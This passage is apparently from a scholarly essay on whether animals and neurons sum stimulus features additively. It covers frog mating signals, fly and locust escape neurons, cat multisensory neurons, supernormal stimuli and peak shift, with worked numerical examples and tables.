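This matches the "only when both are present" row of the two-by-two table, and a hidden sum explains it poorly. Even if the experimenters missed a small benefit from each late signal, the two benefits should add up to a fairly small one, yet the pair together increased attractiveness as much as a well-timed chuck. A sum could produce that jump only if attractiveness rose very steeply once the total passed a certain point.

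Ryan proposes that the sac fills the gap between the whine and the chuck, so the female perceives them as a single call. He compares this to an illusion in human hearing, in which loud noise between two beeps makes them sound like one continuous tone. Females in a chorus have to work out which sounds and movements belong to the same male, and the artificial signal may trigger the process they normally use to do this. The late sac would then add nothing of its own to the female's response, but would allow the chuck to contribute to it.

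How a female túngara frog combines signals also depends on the call. In *Interactions between complex multisensory signal components result in unexpected mate choice responses*, Stange, Page and colleagues (2017) studied how females integrate signals of varying complexity, and Mitoyen and colleagues report that the females did not combine them additively. Frog species differ in this respect. In squirrel treefrogs, the sight of a model male made an unattractively slow call more attractive, which is the kind of substitution that Seitz's rule predicts. In a similar test with túngara females, a robotic frog did not make an unattractive call more attractive.

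Timing also determines whether a visual signal is useful. *Can you hear/see me?* used robotic frogs as part of the signal when the vocal sac moved in time with the call, and as visual noise when it did not. Females kept their usual preference for the more attractive call when the noise affected only one sense, but combining sight and sound did not always help them choose. A fixed weight for "inflating sac" cannot cover both uses, so the feature has to be something like "a sac inflating in time with this call".

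### A rival that has to be in one place

In the brilliant-thighed poison frog of South America, a male's response to a rival depends on a similar relation in space. Males defend territories, and a rival's call alone is enough to make one approach, according to *The anuran vocal sac*. In earlier experiments, males attacked only if they also saw a pulsating vocal sac. Rising response thresholds like those of Seitz's cichlids could explain this, with the call providing enough stimulation for an approach and the sac adding enough for an attack.

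Separating the sight and sound in space is a better test because both features are still present. In *The role of personality and experience in bimodal signal integration*, Bharath, Peignier and colleagues (2026) placed a model frog with a silicone sac two metres from each of 31 males in French Guiana. They played calls from a loudspeaker directly behind the model, or 30 or 60 cm to one side.

| Distance between sac and call | Males that attacked the model, out of 31 |
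|---|---|
| 0 cm | 13 |
| 30 cm | 10 |
| 60 cm | 5 |

The drop suggests that a male responds most strongly when the call and the sac seem to come from the same frog, since separating them by 60 cm should have made little difference if their effects simply added. But at 60 cm most males went to the loudspeaker first, where they had less opportunity to attack the model. Part of the drop may therefore reflect where the males went rather than how they combined the signals.

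Bharath and colleagues also found no clear difference between 0 and 30 cm, whereas in earlier work attacks were consistent up to 12 cm and fell sharply from 25 cm. A pulsating sac is not always needed, since younger males are more likely than older ones to attack a model without a sac when a call accompanies it.

### How common the exceptions are

Responses to simple relations between features are probably normal. The gaping of nestling thrushes depends on the size of the head relative to the body, and the effect of a cichlid's eye-bar depends on the bar's angle to the fish's body. Lorenz thought that nearly all innate responses to sound depend on the intervals between notes rather than absolute pitch. The only exception he was sure of was a female cricket, whose ear responds to a single pitch. Mechanisms based on one complicated relation seem rare, but the figure of two known cases is Lorenz's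 own count, and he defended the additive rule.

It is harder to judge how often separate signals interact. In Partan and Marler's classification of signals that use more than one sense, adding a second signal may enhance or suppress the response to the first, or it may produce a new response that neither signal produces alone. They call this last case emergence, and the chicks' aversion is an example.

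Mitoyen and colleagues list 19 findings that complex courtship brings a benefit, grouped by what the complexity seems to achieve. Only three are under the heading of interactions that create new information. Two of these concern the túngara frog, and the third concerns brown-headed cowbirds, in which the intensity of a male's visual display changes how attractive his song is. Three findings under another heading also depend on how signals are combined. *Drosophila virilis* needs every element of the courtship, and both a wolf spider and the túngara frog respond better when the signals coincide.

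Six out of 19 is not a reliable estimate of how common interactions are in nature, because the reviewers chose findings that showed a benefit, and few of the experiments behind them tested for addition. Mitoyen and colleagues complain that researchers usually present each signal alone and rarely ask how females combine them. Presenting signals alone cannot reveal an interaction, so the exceptions may well be more common in nature than they are in this list. But researchers who look for interactions tend to pick animals in which they expect them, such as the túngara frog.

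All-or-nothing cases like the tick's are easy to find, but most are ambiguous. A reversal like the toad's is much stronger evidence that a response depends on how features are combined, but few studies include the measurements needed to detect one.

### When a relation can count as a feature

Defenders of the rule answer all these cases by saying that an x in the formula can itself be a relation, such as the alignment of a stripe with its movement or the delay between two sounds. The animal works out the relation first, and the relation's effect then adds to those of the other features.

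The reply works well for another peculiarity of toads. They snap at the front end of a black stripe moving across a white background, but at the back end of a white stripe on a black one, so they often miss the white stripe. In both cases they snap at the end where light gives way to dark as the stripe passes. This single feature, local darkening, explains why the front end seems to attract the toad in one case and not in the other. Some cells in the toad's eye respond to local darkening, and an experimenter can measure it without first seeing where the toad snaps.

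The toad's preference for stripes that move lengthwise passes part of the same test, because it holds for any direction of movement and when the colours change. It is less clear whether the effect of alignment adds to the effects of other features. Toads distinguish lengthwise from crosswise stripes less sharply when the stripe is white on black, so the effect of alignment depends somewhat on contrast. The two features could interact, or responses to white stripes could be near their ceiling, since small white objects already draw more turns than black ones of the same size.

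The reply becomes empty when the defender invents a new feature for each result that does not fit. With four features that are either present or absent, there are 2⁴ = 16 possible dummies. Seitz's rule describes them all with five numbers, one for the plain dummy and one weight for each feature. If we add a feature for every pair, every set of three and the full set of four, the total rises to

**1 + 4 + 6 + 4 + 1 = 16.**

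A sum with 16 adjustable numbers for 16 dummies can fit any set of responses, so it predicts nothing.

The jackdaw case comes close to this. Calling "black, limp and carried" one feature renames the conjunction without explaining it. The name would add something if it predicted a new result, such as how strongly the birds react to a dark grey cloth or a slightly stiff one.

For the túngara frog, "late chuck with late sac" is an equally empty feature, but "a chuck with no gap before it" can be tested. If Ryan is right, other signals that fill the gap, such as a burst of noise or the movement of a different object, might also make the late chuck attractive. A sac that inflated after the chuck should not. If both predictions held, one could treat continuity as a feature and ask whether its effect adds to those of loudness and pitch. But the female would have to join the sounds into one call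 before any adding began, and Seitz's rule does not explain how she does that.

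## Recordings from neurons that combine features

To find out whether a neuron adds up features, researchers have to record from it while changing its inputs, because a female frog's choice of mate shows only the end result of how her brain processes a call. The most complete work of this kind is on the fruit fly's giant fibers, a pair of large neurons that trigger an innate jump away from approaching objects.

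### Size and speed of an approaching object

An object on a collision course takes up more and more of a fly's view, and it expands faster as it gets closer. The fly can therefore use two features, the object's angular size θ and the speed at which that angle grows. For an object of half-width l approaching at speed v, the two are related by

**expansion speed = (1 − cos θ) ÷ (l/v)**

with the result in radians per second. Suppose an object 2 cm across approaches at 1 metre per second. When it fills 60° of the view, it is expanding at about 2,900° per second. At a quarter of the approach speed, it expands at only about 700° per second when it reaches the same size. By changing l/v, an experimenter can therefore vary expansion speed while comparing responses at the same angular size.

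LC4 cells signal expansion speed to the fly's giant fiber, and LPLC2 cells signal size. Together, these two cell types make 98.5% of the giant fiber's direct synapses from the optic lobe, the fly's visual centre, according to *The Drosophila escape motor circuit shows differential vulnerability to aging* (2025). Researchers therefore know nearly all of the neuron's direct visual inputs, whereas the Groningen group never found out what their dummy eggs lacked.

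### Removing one input at a time

In *Feature integration drives probabilistic behavior in Fly escape response*, von Reyn and colleagues (2017) genetically removed the LC4 cells and recorded the voltage inside the giant fiber while simulated objects approached the fly. The response no longer depended on expansion speed but still depended on size. They described the normal response as a sum of four terms: excitation by speed through LC4, excitation by size through other cells, inhibition by size through LC4, and inhibition by size through other cells.

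The source of the size signal was still unknown. Ache, Polsky and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Basis for Looming Size and Velocity Encoding*, traced it to LPLC2. When they silenced those cells, the giant fiber lost the size part of its response and kept the speed part. Their model of the normal response is simpler than the earlier one:

**voltage = w × expansion speed + f(size)**

Here f is a bell-shaped curve that peaks at a preferred size. The sum reproduced the rise and fall of the voltage during an approach and predicted when the voltage would peak. The sum is Seitz's formula with two features, before the function g turns the total into a response.

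The silencing experiments are better evidence for addition than the fit. Silencing either input left the other feature's part of the response in place, whereas the whole response would have disappeared if the neuron multiplied size and speed. The two studies also agree, since the speed component that disappeared without LC4 is the one that remained without LPLC2.

A modest interaction could still have gone undetected. Size and speed rise together in every approach, so a flexible curve for size can account for some of an interaction between them. Also, subtracting the response of a fly without LC4 from that of a normal fly gives LC4's contribution only if the inputs add.

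### Synapses as weights

In the giant fiber, a weight corresponds physically to the number of synapses an input cell makes. Moreno-Sanchez, Vasserman and colleagues (2024), in *Morphology and synapse topography optimize linear encoding of synapse numbers*, built a computer model of the neuron from electron-microscope images and activated its synapses one by one. A single synapse changed the voltage at its own location by 0.2 to 5 millivolts, but at the place where the neuron starts its spikes, the change was only 0.045 to 0.061 millivolts. Each synapse therefore counts about equally, and a cell with 15 of them adds roughly 0.8 millivolts.

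The effect of an input cell grew in proportion to its number of synapses, but only while fewer than about 100 synapses were active. Beyond that, each extra synapse added less, because open synapses make the membrane leakier. Moreno-Sanchez and colleagues expect a natural approaching object to activate only a handful of cells, which would keep the neuron near its linear range. Their model leaves out the voltage-sensitive channels that a living neuron uses to amplify signals and fire. In its assessment, the journal eLife called the analysis incomplete, partly for that reason.

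Genes help set these weights. *Molecular gradients shape synaptic specificity of a visuomotor transformation* (Dombrovski, Zang and colleagues, 2025) describes a surface protein on LPLC2 cells that binds to a partner protein on the giant fiber. Cells that view the upper and lower parts of the visual field have different amounts of this protein, which regulates how many synapses each cell makes with the giant fiber. So a fly's development can give some positions in its view more weight than others without any experience of predators. This is close to the innate releasing mechanism that ethologists proposed.

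### From a graded total to a jump

Summed input can raise the giant fiber's voltage a long way without any visible effect. In experiments reported in *Synaptic gradients transform object location to action*, flies saw three dark discs expand to 30° at 500° per second. Three other types of neuron that carry signals from the brain to the body fired, but the giant fiber's voltage rose without producing a spike. The sum is graded, but the act it triggers is all-or-nothing. If the voltage reaches the threshold, one spike is enough to make a resting fly leap into the air, according to *Visual processing in the fly, from photoreceptors to behavior*.

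In an invented example of how the threshold affects the two features, each degree of size adds 0.1 millivolts, each degree per second of expansion adds 0.002 millivolts, and the neuron fires at 10 millivolts. For simplicity, the example treats the effect of size as linear, although the curve is bell-shaped.

| 2 cm object approaching at | Size when the neuron fires | Millivolts from size | Millivolts from speed |
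|---|---|---|---|
| 1 metre per second | about 54° | 5.4 | 4.6 |
| 0.25 metres per second | about 78° | 7.8 | 2.2 |

The fast object triggers the neuron at a smaller size because its speed contributes more to the total. This is substitution, as in Tinbergen's graylings, but here researchers can measure the total itself.

The difference in size matters because other neurons can also trigger take-off. Fotowat and colleagues (2009) found such neurons, which signal when an approaching object reaches a threshold angular size. Their activity closely matches the timing of a slower, more complex take-off. The fly prepares its wings before it jumps, so it gets away later but flies more steadily. Flies with silenced giant fibers still take off, but only in this slower way, and *Shorter-duration escapes driven by Drosophila giant interneurons promote survival during predation* (2025) reports that fewer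 of them survive attacks by damselflies.

If the slower route starts at 65° whatever the object's speed, the fast object in the table sets off the giant fiber first, at 54°, about 20 milliseconds before contact. The slow object reaches 65° before the giant fiber fires, more than 60 milliseconds before contact, so the fly has time to prepare its wings. The same sum can therefore lead to two different take-offs. Von Reyn and colleagues found a bias in this direction, with flies more likely to make the rapid jump when the object approached fast.

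Flies without working LPLC2 cells do not make the fast escape when an object approaches, even though the speed signal still reaches the giant fiber. This fits either a rule that requires both features or a sum that falls short of its threshold. But when researchers add light-sensitive proteins to LC4 cells, which carry the speed signal, and activate those cells with light, flies make the fast escape with no object approaching. This result counts against a rule that requires both features and fits a sum in which the speed signal alone is normally too weak. The light may activate many more LC4 cells at once than any real object does, so the experiment doesn't show how the circuit usually responds.

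### A locust neuron that multiplies

Locusts also have to detect approaching objects, and one of their neurons combines the same two features differently. Gabbiani, Krapp and Laurent studied this neuron, the lobula giant motion detector, by recording from the cell it drives. The firing peaked 15 to 35 milliseconds after the object reached a particular angular size. That angular size varied between animals, from 15° to 40°, but in each locust it was the same for objects of different sizes and speeds.

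The usual equation for the neuron explains how this can happen. Leaving out the delay, it is

**firing rate = C × expansion speed × e^(−α × θ)**

where C and α are constants and θ is in radians. Speed excites the neuron and size suppresses it. Early in the approach, the growing speed wins and the firing rate rises. Later the suppression wins and it falls. To find the peak, we can take logarithms and put in the earlier formula for expansion speed:

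**log rate = log C − log(l/v) + log(1 − cos θ) − αθ**

The size and speed of the object appear only in log(l/v), which stays constant during an approach and so cannot move the peak. Setting the slope with respect to θ to zero gives

**sin θ ÷ (1 − cos θ) = α, or tan(θ/2) = 1/α.**

If α is 4, the peak always comes at about 28°. Faster approaches produce more firing, but at the same angular size.

Taking the logarithm also turns the product into a sum, and the neuron seems to do something similar. Jones and Gabbiani (2012) modelled the signals arriving at the cell and concluded that expansion speed becomes logarithmic between the opening of the synapses and the voltage where spikes start. Inhibition supplies the negative term of the sum, and an exponential step then converts the combined voltage into firing. Wang and colleagues (2018) identified a small population of inhibitory neurons that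 jointly signal the object's angular size, and confirmed that the locust neuron's firing combines excitation and inhibition non-linearly.

The locust's firing rate therefore does not follow an additive rule. The step before it, however, may well be a weighted sum with a negative weight for size, like the excitation and inhibition that Ewert proposed for the toad. In the formula for Seitz's rule, the f for speed is a logarithm and g is an exponential. The fly's giant fiber differs because its voltage follows expansion speed rather than its logarithm.

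### Sight and sound in the cat's midbrain

Neurons in the superior colliculus, the mammalian counterpart of the toad's optic tectum, help a cat turn towards things it sees or hears. Many respond to both sights and sounds. In *Evaluating the Operations Underlying Multisensory Integration in the Cat Superior Colliculus*, Stanford, Quessy and Stein (2005) recorded the responses of single neurons to a visual stimulus, a sound, and both together, at a range of intensities. They then compared the response to the pair with the sum of the separate responses.

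Most combinations of stimuli gave a response consistent with simple addition. Responses larger than the sum occurred mainly when both stimuli were barely effective alone. Responses smaller than the sum were uncommon and came mainly from pairing the most effective stimuli.

A neuron that adds its inputs could produce this whole pattern if it has a threshold and a ceiling. Suppose it fires one spike for every unit of input above 10. A weak light and a weak sound of 12 units each produce 2 spikes when presented alone but 14 together, far more than the 4 predicted by adding the separate responses. A strong light and sound of 40 units each produce 30 spikes alone and 70 together, only a little above the predicted 60. If the neuron cannot fire more than 50 spikes, the strong pair produces 50, which is below the prediction.

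Stanford and colleagues considered this explanation and found two problems with it. First, few individual neurons changed all the way from responding more than the sum to responding less than the sum. Second, the colliculus also receives signals from the cortex, and blocking those signals removes the extra response to a pair but leaves the responses to sight alone and sound alone intact. If a neuron merely added its two sensory inputs, blocking the cortical signals should not stop it from adding them.

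Alvarado, Vaughan and colleagues (2007), in *Multisensory Versus Unisensory Integration*, repeated the test in three anaesthetised cats and also tried pairs of visual stimuli. They presented each stimulus and each pair eight times. Adding each of the eight responses to light to each of the eight to sound gives 64 sums. A computer drew eight of these sums and averaged them, and did this 10,000 times to show how much the average would vary by chance if the neuron simply added. They rejected addition only if the real response to the pair lay about two standard deviations or more from the predicted sum.

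Their results for sight and sound matched the earlier ones, but two lights produced a different pattern.

| | Light and sound | Two lights |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons with a significantly stronger response to at least one pair than to its better stimulus alone | 87% | 18% |
| Responses significantly weaker than to the better stimulus alone | 1.3% | 18.7% |

The response to light and sound together exceeded the response to the better stimulus alone by an average of 280% at the lowest intensities, and by far less at the highest. Two lights usually gave about the same response as the better light alone. To explain this, Alvarado and colleagues tested whether a further 51 neurons followed the stronger light or averaged the two. Only five consistently followed the stronger light and 11 averaged the two, while 30 showed no consistent rule.

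"Additive" here means that the test found no clear departure from a sum. With only eight trials, a neuron whose responses vary a lot will often pass this test even if its responses are not additive. A finding that a neuron is not additive is therefore more certain than a finding that it is.

The two lights were also separate bars, whereas the eye-bar and orange patch in Seitz's experiments belong to one fish. A cat can look at only one place at a time, so it makes sense for two separate lights to compete. A light and a sound from the same place, however, probably have the same cause. The result shows a limit to how much repeating a stimulus helps, but it does not show how a neuron would combine the colour and shape of one object.

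Timing complicates these tests further. In recordings from mice, *Functional specialisation of multisensory temporal integration in the mouse superior colliculus* (2025) found typical delays of 21 milliseconds for sounds and 69 for visual stimuli, so a flash and a click that start together reach the colliculus about 50 milliseconds apart. Alvarado and colleagues delayed the sound by that amount for some of their neurons, because otherwise the two responses might hardly have overlapped. *Nonlinear visuoauditory integration in the mouse superior colliculus* (Ito, Si and colleagues, 2021) found that neurons in the mouse colliculus combine sight and sound non-linearly, which is more evidence against a universal sum.

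The cat's near-addition is not innate, either. Wang, Yu and colleagues report in *Experience Creates the Multisensory Transform in the Superior Colliculus* that neurons in the colliculus need experience of sights and sounds together to develop their normal way of combining them. In cats without that experience, a light and a sound together draw no stronger response than the more effective of the two alone. Yu, Cuppini and colleagues found in *Cross-modal competition* that the two signals still interact in such cats, and their title describes the interaction as competition. Lorenz associated summation with unlearned recognition, and the giant fiber is much better evidence than the colliculus that a circuit for an unlearned response computes a weighted sum.

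### When neurons and behaviour follow different rules

Curio had to infer a flycatcher's motivation from its calls before he could test whether features added. With an electrode in the neuron, researchers can measure its summed input directly, even when the sum is too small to cause any behaviour, and then examine separately how the neuron converts that sum into spikes. They can also remove one input and measure the response that remains.

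Recording from neurons makes a claim that features add more definite. "Size and speed add in the giant fiber's voltage" refers to one place in one circuit, and another laboratory can check it without deciding what unit a fly's behaviour should have. Recording does not make one scale of measurement the true one, however. In a single locust cell, whether the features add depends on whether voltage or firing rate is measured.

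The addition in the giant fiber doesn't carry over to the fly's jumps, because the threshold and the competing slower route come after it. Additive behaviour also doesn't prove that any neuron adds. When tethered fruit flies receive a visual cue and a smell together, the change in their wingbeat while the smell lasts is almost exactly the sum of the changes each cue causes alone. Sight and smell may act on the wings through separate pathways that meet only in the final control of the flight muscles, in which case no cell that recognises objects would need to add them. Deviations from addition in separate neurons can also cancel out. If one neuron fires 5 spikes more than a sum predicts and another 5 fewer, a muscle that responds equally to both will behave as if each had added perfectly.

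## Why a weighted sum favours extreme stimuli

If an animal adds up features, the natural object rarely has the highest possible total. Tinbergen's male sticklebacks courted a crude model with a swollen abdomen more intensely than a real dead female, and the Groningen gulls preferred an oversized green egg to real ones. Adding up features explains such preferences, provided that each feature's effect keeps growing as the feature exceeds its natural value.

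Leaving out readiness, the total in Seitz's rule is

**total = w₁·f₁(x₁) + … + wₙ·fₙ(xₙ).**

Each feature appears in only one term, so changing one feature leaves the other terms alone. A small increase in feature i changes the total at the rate

**wᵢ × (slope of fᵢ at xᵢ),**

which does not depend on any other feature. If this rate is positive at every value the feature can take, raising the feature always helps, and its best value is the highest one possible. If the rate is always negative, as it may be for the calming orange patch on Leong's fish, the best value is the lowest. The best stimulus therefore has every feature at one end of its range. The typical natural value plays no part in the calculation. Nor does the function g move the maximum, because the response never falls as the total rises, though a ceiling can make several stimuli equally effective.

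Addition also makes the best stimulus easy to find. Four features with five grades each give 5⁴ = 625 possible dummies. If the effects add, an experimenter can test only 17 of them, a standard dummy and four variations on each feature, and then combine the best grades. If the features interact, the best grade of one may depend on the others, so the combined dummy may not be the most effective.

### The same eggs under two scores

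Suppose two birds judge eggs by size, speckling and greenness, each on a scale from 0 to 10. A typical egg has 5 of each, and size counts double. The first bird adds up the features:

**sum = 2 × size + speckling + greenness**

The second compares each egg with the typical one:

**mismatch = 2 × (size − 5)² + (speckling − 5)² + (greenness − 5)²**

The first bird prefers the egg with the highest sum, and the second prefers the egg with the lowest mismatch.

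| Egg | Size | Speckling | Greenness | Sum | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 | 0 |
| Unspeckled | 5 | 0 | 5 | 15 | 25 |
| Unspeckled giant | 10 | 0 | 5 | 25 | 75 |
| Maximum of everything | 10 | 10 | 10 | 40 | 100 |

The giant unspeckled egg loses 5 points for its missing speckles but gains 10 for its size, so the first bird prefers it to a typical egg. The second bird counts the extra size as another fault. In its scoring, closeness in one feature can partly offset a departure in another, but no egg can score higher than the typical one.

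Some insects make mistakes like the first bird's. In 1983 the entomologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz reported that males of an Australian jewel beetle tried to mate with discarded beer bottles. The bottles were brown and studded with small glass bumps. They lacked most of a beetle's features, so the males must have responded to the few that the bottles had in abundance. The observation alone doesn't show how much the colour, size and bumps each contributed.

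A mismatch of this kind is also a sum, so additivity alone does not favour extremes. The two birds differ in whether f keeps rising. An experimenter who has shown that features add still has to test each one beyond its natural range to find out whether exaggerating it strengthens the response.

Nor does a preference for extremes prove that an animal adds, since a product of rising effects would favour the same egg.

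### Small exaggerations in many features

A stimulus can have an extreme total without being extreme in any one feature. Suppose n features vary independently among natural objects and have equal weights. If we measure each feature in its own standard deviations, the variance of the total is n and its standard deviation is √n. Raising every feature by one standard deviation raises the total by n, so

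**shift in the total = n ÷ √n = √n standard deviations.**

With 16 features, the total moves by 4 of its own standard deviations. The last column of the table assumes totals follow a normal distribution.

| Features raised by one standard deviation each | Shift in the total, in its own standard deviations | Natural objects with a total at least as high |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 in 6 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 in 44 |
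| 9 | 3 | 1 in 740 |
| 16 | 4 | 1 in 32,000 |

About one natural object in six is at least as large as the exaggerated one, about one in six is at least as dark, and the same is true of each other feature. The exaggerated object is unusual because all its features deviate in the direction that raises the score, while in most natural objects high values of some features offset low values of others.

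The exaggerated object is unremarkable when scored by its distance from the average, even though its sum is higher than that of nearly every natural object. Its squared distance is 1 + 1 + … + 1 = 16. The squared distance of a natural object also averages 16, because each of its features has a variance of 1. About 45% of natural objects are at least as far from the average as the exaggerated one.

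The calculation applies to any additive score, including that of a reward model, a network trained to score a language model's answers, but real features may not meet its assumptions. If one feature has a weight of 10 and the other 15 have a weight of 1, raising them all shifts the total by only 25 ÷ √115, or about 2.3 standard deviations. Correlations matter too. If every pair of features has a correlation of r, the shift is

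**√(n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)).**

With 16 features and a correlation of only 0.2, this is 2 instead of 4. Adding more features with the same correlation could never raise it above √5, or about 2.2. When large eggs also tend to be dark and heavily speckled, some natural eggs already have very high totals, so a dummy that combines these features is less exceptional.

The number of features is also small for most animals. Leong found two markings that affected biting, and the Groningen group worked with four kinds of egg feature. Large exaggerations of a few features probably explain the classic supernormal dummies better than small exaggerations of many.

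### Why evolution or learning might produce such a score

A score that keeps rising for objects far larger than any real egg looks like a poor way to recognise eggs. Yet it can be the best possible rule for telling two kinds of object apart. Suppose a bird has to distinguish eggs from stones by length alone. Eggs average 7 cm and stones average 5 cm, and both follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1 cm. For an object of length x, the bird needs to know how much more often eggs have that length than stones do. The logarithm of this ratio is

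**log ratio = (x − 5)²/2 − (x − 7)²/2 = 2 × (x − 6).**

The squares cancel and leave a straight line. If eggs and stones are equally common, a 7 cm object is about 7 times as likely to be an egg as a stone, a 9 cm object about 400 times, and a 12 cm object about 160,000 times. Hardly any eggs are 12 cm long, but even fewer stones are.

With several independent features, the ratios multiply and their logarithms add. The best rule is then a weighted sum in which

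**weight of a feature = (average for eggs − average for stones) ÷ variance.**

The features that differ most between eggs and stones, and vary least within each group, get the largest weights. The bird accepts anything whose total exceeds a threshold, which depends on how common stones are and how much harm each kind of mistake does. If the features are correlated in the same way among eggs as among stones, the best rule is still a weighted sum, but with different weights.

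The result depends on eggs and stones varying equally in length. If the standard deviation is still 1 cm for eggs but 2 cm for stones, the squares no longer cancel, and the log ratio peaks at about 7.7 cm, slightly above the length of the average egg. Above about 9.6 cm, an object is more likely to be a stone, because stones vary more in length. If eggs vary more than stones instead, the log ratio rises towards both ends of the scale, and the bird should accept very short objects as well as very long ones.

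The linear-classifier argument can explain why gulls prefer large eggs, but probably not why the preference extended to about twice the normal length. A gull's eggs probably vary less than the stones, shells and rubbish around its nest, so the best rule for telling eggs from these objects would respond most strongly to an egg not much larger than normal.

Extremes may also be favoured partly because natural selection cannot shape responses to objects that animals never meet. *A Note on the Evolutionary Significance of "Supernormal" Stimuli* (Staddon, 1975) took up the evolutionary side of the question. A plausible account is that pebbles and other small objects are common, so a gull that accepts them wastes time and warmth, whereas eggs twice the normal size hardly exist outside experiments, so a gull that would prefer one loses nothing. Selection would then keep the score low for small objects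 and have little effect on the score for giant ones.

This account predicts that animals respond most to exaggeration in the direction where there is least to confuse with the real object. To test this, researchers should establish what else the species regularly encounters before they see which dummies the animals prefer. Otherwise they could find a source of confusion to explain almost any preference.

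The same problem arises in learning. An animal that has learned from objects 5 to 8 cm long has no experience of 12 cm ones, so its response to them depends on how its nervous system extends the learned pattern.

### Peak shift in pigeons

In learning experiments, researchers can choose which alternatives an animal has to tell apart. In the best-known example, published in 1959, H. M. Hanson gave hungry pigeons food at irregular intervals for pecking a key lit with green light of 550 nanometres (nm). One group saw only this colour. Another group also saw a slightly yellower light of 570 nm, which never brought food. Hanson then tested both groups with a range of colours. The first group pecked most at 550 nm. The second pecked most at about 540 nm, which had never been followed by food. Its preference had moved away from the unrewarded light, an effect psychologists call peak shift.

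John Staddon's textbook chapter *Stimulus Control and Performance* derives the effect from two bell curves, one centred on the rewarded colour and the other on the unrewarded one. Colours like the rewarded one encourage pecking. Colours like the unrewarded one encourage other activities, such as turning away, which compete with pecking for time. Apart from a constant, the amount of pecking is then a weighted difference:

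**pecking = A × similarity to 550 nm − B × similarity to 570 nm**

To see how this moves the peak, suppose A and B are both 1 and each bell curve has a standard deviation of 20 nm.

| Colour tested | Similarity to 550 nm | Similarity to 570 nm | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 530 nm | 0.61 | 0.14 | 0.47 |
| 540 nm | 0.88 | 0.32 | 0.56 |
| 550 nm | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| 560 nm | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.00 |

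Moving from 550 to 540 nm reduces similarity to the rewarded colour by 0.12 but reduces similarity to the unrewarded one by 0.29. The peak is at about 539 nm, close to Hanson's result, although I chose the width of the curves for illustration. If the unrewarded light is at 590 nm instead, the two curves overlap less and the peak moves back to about 546 nm. Hanson also found larger shifts when the two training colours were closer together.

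Peak shift resembles a supernormal stimulus because an animal responds more strongly to a new stimulus than to the one it knows. But the preference does not continue indefinitely. In the invented example, the difference at 510 nm is only 0.12 because that colour is unlike both training colours. *Peak Shift Discrimination Learning as a Mechanism of Signal Evolution* (Lynn, Cnaani and Papaj, 2005) describes peak shift as a "directional, but limited" preference for unusual stimuli, or avoidance of them. According to the paper, biologists have mainly applied the idea to the evolution of warning colours and of limited differences between the sexes.

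### From receptor activity to open-ended preferences

Bell curves cannot explain why some preferences keep rising. Stefano Ghirlanda and Magnus Enquist addressed this in *The Geometry of Stimulus Control* by describing each stimulus as a pattern of activity across the receptor cells of a sense organ. To compare two patterns, they multiply the activity of each receptor in one pattern by its activity in the other and add the products. They call the result the overlap. An animal's response to a new stimulus then depends on its overlap with the rewarded pattern minus its overlap with the unrewarded one. Collecting the terms for each receptor gives

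**score = Σ (activity in rewarded pattern − activity in unrewarded pattern) × activity in new pattern,**

where Σ means adding over all the receptors. This is a weighted sum, and its weights are differences between two patterns, much like the weights in the rule for telling eggs from stones.

Overlap differs from similarity because a stimulus can overlap with the rewarded pattern more than that pattern overlaps with itself. Suppose a quiet sound activates each of four receptors at 0.4 and a louder one activates each at 0.6, and only the louder one brings food. Each receptor then has a weight of 0.2. The quiet sound scores 0.32 and the rewarded sound 0.48, but an even louder sound that activates each at 0.8 scores 0.64. A similarity measure would rank the loudest sound below the rewarded one.

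Rats behaved roughly as the overlap model predicts. Huff, Sherman and Cohn trained them with noises of 78 and 87 decibels, rewarding the louder noise for one group and the quieter noise for another. In both groups, responding increased from the unrewarded noise towards the rewarded one.

The same rule produces a peak for colour because each type of receptor responds most to one wavelength. As the wavelength shortens, activity in some receptors rises, then falls once the light passes the wavelength to which they respond best. Changing the wavelength cannot keep raising activity in the receptors with positive weights while lowering it in those with negative weights. The score would keep rising if activity could keep changing in this way, but the available stimuli produce only part of the range of receptor activity. A peak in an animal's responses therefore does not show that the animal compares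 stimuli with a stored ideal.

Ghirlanda and Enquist proposed an experiment to distinguish between the two explanations. The rewarded stimulus could be a pair of white lights with intensities of 3 and 7, and the unrewarded stimulus the same pair reversed (7 and 3). Their model predicts a stronger response to lights of 1 and 9 than to the rewarded pair, although the total intensity is the same. A score based on distance from the rewarded pair predicts a weaker response.

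Ghirlanda and Enquist also applied their overlap model to innate preferences. Ringed plovers lay light brown eggs with dark brown speckles, but in 1937 Otto Koehler and A. Zagarus found that the birds preferred white dummies with black speckles. If evolution has shaped the birds to tell eggs from brownish-grey sand, the model predicts a preference for eggs whose light parts are lighter and dark parts darker than those of a real egg. Ghirlanda and Enquist treat this explanation as provisional because the original experiment did not include other dummies. They suggest testing a plain sand-coloured egg and a dark egg with light speckles. According to their model, plovers should prefer the normal egg to the plain one, and the plain one to the dark one.

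The model cannot explain an animal that responds to A or B alone but not to both together, because that requires an interaction between them. It also does poorly at predicting that pigeons respond less as a line tilts away from the rewarded angle, because lines at different angles all activate the same few receptors where they cross. Ghirlanda and Enquist suggest that later stages of the nervous system may first convert receptor activity into features such as angle. This is reasonable, but it means we must again decide which features an animal uses.

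### Lorenz's "open on one side"

Lorenz had described open-ended preferences more simply, writing that some releasing mechanisms are, in a sense, "open on one side", as if they contained the instruction "as big as possible" or "as contrasting as possible". In one of his examples, a male goose responds mainly to a broad horizontal surface near water level, such as the back of a female inviting him to mate. A person swimming beside tame geese presented a much larger surface and regularly prompted mating movements, even in young birds that could not yet fly. These geese had not become sexually attached to people, so the response did not depend on mistaking a person for a familiar partner.

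Lorenz thought this openness arose because releasing mechanisms respond to relations rather than absolute amounts. If a marking only has to be darker than its background, a darker marking meets the condition even better. This explanation works for contrast but not for every relation. The nestling thrushes preferred a head-to-body ratio between the extremes, so a ratio that was too high or too low weakened their response. Whether a mechanism favours extreme stimuli therefore depends more on whether a feature's effect keeps rising than on whether the feature is relational.

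Brood parasites can exploit open-ended responses. For example, a fledged cuckoo in the aviary of Lorenz's colleague Oskar Heinroth got many other insect-eating birds to feed it.

### What stops the climb

The simplest limit on exaggeration is a feature whose effect peaks. If every f has a peak, the best stimulus has each feature at its own peak, and exaggerating any feature further lowers the total. The peaks need not match the natural object, however. An animal could prefer eggs 20% larger than its own and like them no better at 40%, so a preference for a supernormal dummy does not by itself show that the preference has no peak.

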